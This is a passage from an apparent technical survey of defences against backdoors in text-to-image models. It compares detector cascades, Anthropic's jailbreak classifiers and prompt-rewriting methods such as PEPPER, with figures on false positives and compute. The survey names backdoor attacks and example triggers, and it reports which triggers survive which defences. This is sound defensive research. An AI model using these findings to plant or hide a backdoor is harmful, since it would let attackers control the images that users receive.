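| 11.5% | 35 | 1.7% | 5% |
| 5% | 19 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 1% | 9 | 0.15% | 38% |

At NaviT2I's usual threshold, the pair adds 35 passes per prompt, compared with 250 for BlackMirror alone, and refuses far fewer benign prompts than either check alone. However, 19 of every 20 refusals would still be mistaken. The stricter thresholds in the lower rows give better figures, but they would probably reduce NaviT2I's detection rate below 95%.

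The combined detection rate is 90.6%, so the second check loses about four of every 95 attacks that NaviT2I catches. However the two checks' errors are related, the combined detection rate must lie between 90.4% and 95%. The combined false-positive rate is much less certain. If BlackMirror also wrongly flags the unusual prompts that NaviT2I wrongly flags, the rate could be as high as 11.5%, and the second check would add computation without preventing any false alarms. A deployer should therefore choose two checks that measure different things and test them together on benign prompts.

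A second check also cannot catch an attack that the first one misses. Zhai and colleagues' accuracy of 71.7% on EvilEdit implies a detection rate of only about 55% if the false-positive rate was 11.5%, and adding a second check could not raise the combined detection rate above that.

### Published cascades

Engineers call such an arrangement a cascade. Some backdoor defences already use one. For example, BlackMirror has two stages, and T2IShield searches flagged prompts for the trigger. T2IShield can then neutralise the trigger, which took 5 or 63 seconds depending on the method. Wang and colleagues consider these slow stages acceptable because few prompts reach them, but how many do depends partly on the false-positive rate. If the detector flagged 11.5% of benign prompts, the 39-second search would add an average of 4.5 seconds per prompt, about a third of the generation time.

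*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) applies a cascade to training data instead of live prompts. A coarse score first picks out image-caption pairs that are clearly benign or clearly poisoned. A finer test then compares other pairs with a reference set and applies a rank-based threshold related to the quantile rule.

*SPOT* (2026) describes a two-stage cascade for image prompts that are openly unsafe rather than triggered. First, a language model scores many candidate wordings from the text alone, which takes little compute. The second stage generates images for only the most promising candidates, and a vision-language model scores them. A candidate passes only if its image meets the safety threshold, so an error in the first stage wastes time but cannot let an unsafe image through. But in a backdoor cascade that clears prompts at the first stage, a triggered prompt missed there gets no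 second check.

Ready-made text scanners would need even less computation as a first stage. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that generate images one token at a time, tested four of them on 100 clean prompts and 100 triggered versions for each type of trigger. A gibberish detector flagged 70% of the prompts with look-alike letters and none of the clean ones, but it missed nearly all inserted trigger words. Two scanners designed to catch malicious instructions flagged almost nothing. Zero false alarms in 100 clean prompts is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 3% would produce none about one time in 20.

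### What deployed classifiers achieve

The best public figures on large-scale prompt screening come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. Its classifiers screen for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety rules) rather than backdoor triggers, but the figures show what false-positive rates and overheads a large service may consider acceptable.

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Anthropic's researchers later wrote that these figures had limited the system's practicality. By that standard, NaviT2I's expected false-positive rate is about 30 times too high.

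Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced that design with a cascade, in which a linear probe escalates suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. The probe calculates a weighted sum of activations the model already produces while writing its answer. They estimate that, for one open model, such a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small separate classifier.

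Starting in December 2025, the researchers ran the system on live traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which records what the system would have done. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate must be lower.

| System | Computation relative to the previous generation | Refusals on live traffic |
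|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The percentages in the second column are relative to the older classifiers, not to the language model. The 2025 system added about 23.7% to the model's computation. If the previous generation in the table added the same share, the newest system would add about 0.8%, though this is a rough estimate because the systems protected different models. The two papers also report different refusal rates for the older design, 0.073% here and 0.38% in 2025. The newest system's refusal rate is about a third below the lower figure, but slightly above the rates of the two intermediate systems.

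We can check the formula for expected compute against the two-classifier cascade. The first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates roughly 10% of traffic to it. The expected compute is therefore 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of what running the second classifier on everything would take. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

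Two features of the design could carry over to backdoor detection. The first stage reuses computation that the service needs anyway, as DAA does. The system also combines the stages' scores, adding 55% of the probe's to 45% of the classifier's. A decisive score from one stage can therefore outweigh an uncertain score from the other, and the system misses fewer attacks than it would if both stages had to flag a prompt for it to be refused. The researchers found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why the combination worked well.

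The accuracy of Anthropic's classifiers is harder to transfer to backdoor screening. Anthropic trains them on examples of harmful exchanges, but a deployer looking for an unknown backdoor has no triggered prompts to train on.

### Rewriting every prompt

A service can avoid the problem of false alarms by changing every prompt enough to break a trigger, without trying to detect one. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, do this with small random edits. Their program works in three stages:

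1. Replace look-alike characters with ordinary Latin letters, using a dictionary.
2. Replace some words with synonyms or translate them, so that "white cat" becomes "white gato".
3. Delete, insert or swap a few characters, so that "beautiful car" becomes "beautful car".

The edits reduced the success rates of Rickrolling and the personalisation backdoor from 100% to zero. VillanDiffusion still worked on 28% to 30% of triggered prompts, down from 99% to 100%. Image quality, measured by FID on 3,000 benign captions of faces, improved in every test, for example from 41.4 to 31.3 for Rickrolling.

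These results are hard to apply to an unknown backdoor, because Chew and colleagues chose different edits and settings for different attacks. They left to future work the search for one set of settings that works against all of them. Replacing words with synonyms also fails against some backdoors. The same team later found that EvilEdit still produced its zebra when "beautiful cat" became "pretty neko", because the attack affects words with similar meanings as well as the trigger.

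That result led to *PEPPER*, which the team released in November 2025. It uses GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to rewrite each prompt, so that "latte coffee" might become "beige beverage". The rewritten prompt is also longer, so attention is divided among more words. If it were divided evenly, lengthening a prompt from five tokens to 20 would cut a one-token trigger's share from 20% to 5%.

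The next table shows PEPPER's results on MS-COCO captions that contain a trigger. CLIP classified each image by whether it showed the attacker's target. Three people who checked 200 images agreed with CLIP's labels 99% of the time.

| Attack and trigger | Success rate, before / after | FID, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, look-alike letter | 67% / 0% | 23.4 / 31.8 |
| Personalisation backdoor, "beautiful car" | 30% / 0% | 22.7 / 32.1 |
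| VillanDiffusion, "sks" | 43% / 3% | 28.7 / 36.4 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 100% / 81% | 27.2 / 35.8 |
| EvilEdit, "beautiful cat" | 2% / 3% | 23.7 / 32.1 |

PEPPER works well against attacks on the text encoder but hardly weakens VillanDiffusion's "latte coffee" backdoor. The EvilEdit row is uninformative because the attack rarely worked on these captions even without a defence. On short prompts, PEPPER reduced EvilEdit's success rate from 100% to 32%.

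FID rose by 8 to 10 points in every case in the table. The researchers attribute high FID values mainly to changes in style, not to a failure to draw what the user wanted. A user may still object to such changes, such as a rewritten prompt that turned a beautiful car into "a stunning metallic chariot" on a city street.

Neither paper reports a running time. The dictionary and random edits should take very little time, while translation requires a small language model. PEPPER calls GPT-4.1 for every prompt, which adds a delay and a fee, and sends each user's request to another company. Its longer prompts can also slow down a later check. For example, the prompt for a photo of a beautiful car has three content words, but PEPPER's version has about 16, so NaviT2I would need 17 denoiser passes instead of four.

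PEPPER also combines prompt rewriting with the two detectors it tests. Applying UFID to the rewritten prompts reduced the success rate of the "latte coffee" backdoor from 81% to 9%, while T2IShield reduced it only to 52%. UFID alone reduced it to zero, so rewriting weakened detection of this attack. The paper does not report how many benign prompts the combinations refused.

### Rewriting only the flagged prompts

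A service could instead run a detector first and rewrite only the prompts it flags. A false alarm would then change the style of a picture rather than deny the user a picture, which makes a false-positive rate of 11.5% much easier to accept. About nine in ten benign prompts would reach the model unchanged, and the service would need far fewer calls to a language model.

The drawback is that an attack now succeeds if the detector misses it or if it survives the rewriting. With a detection rate d and success rates of s₀ before rewriting and s₁ after it, the overall success rate is

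(1 − d)s₀ + ds₁

With a detector that catches 95% of triggers, the success rate of the Rickrolling backdoor in the table would fall from 67% to about 3%. The "latte coffee" backdoor would still succeed 82% of the time, so for attacks that survive rewriting, the service would have to refuse the prompt or run a second check. The PEPPER paper did not test this arrangement.
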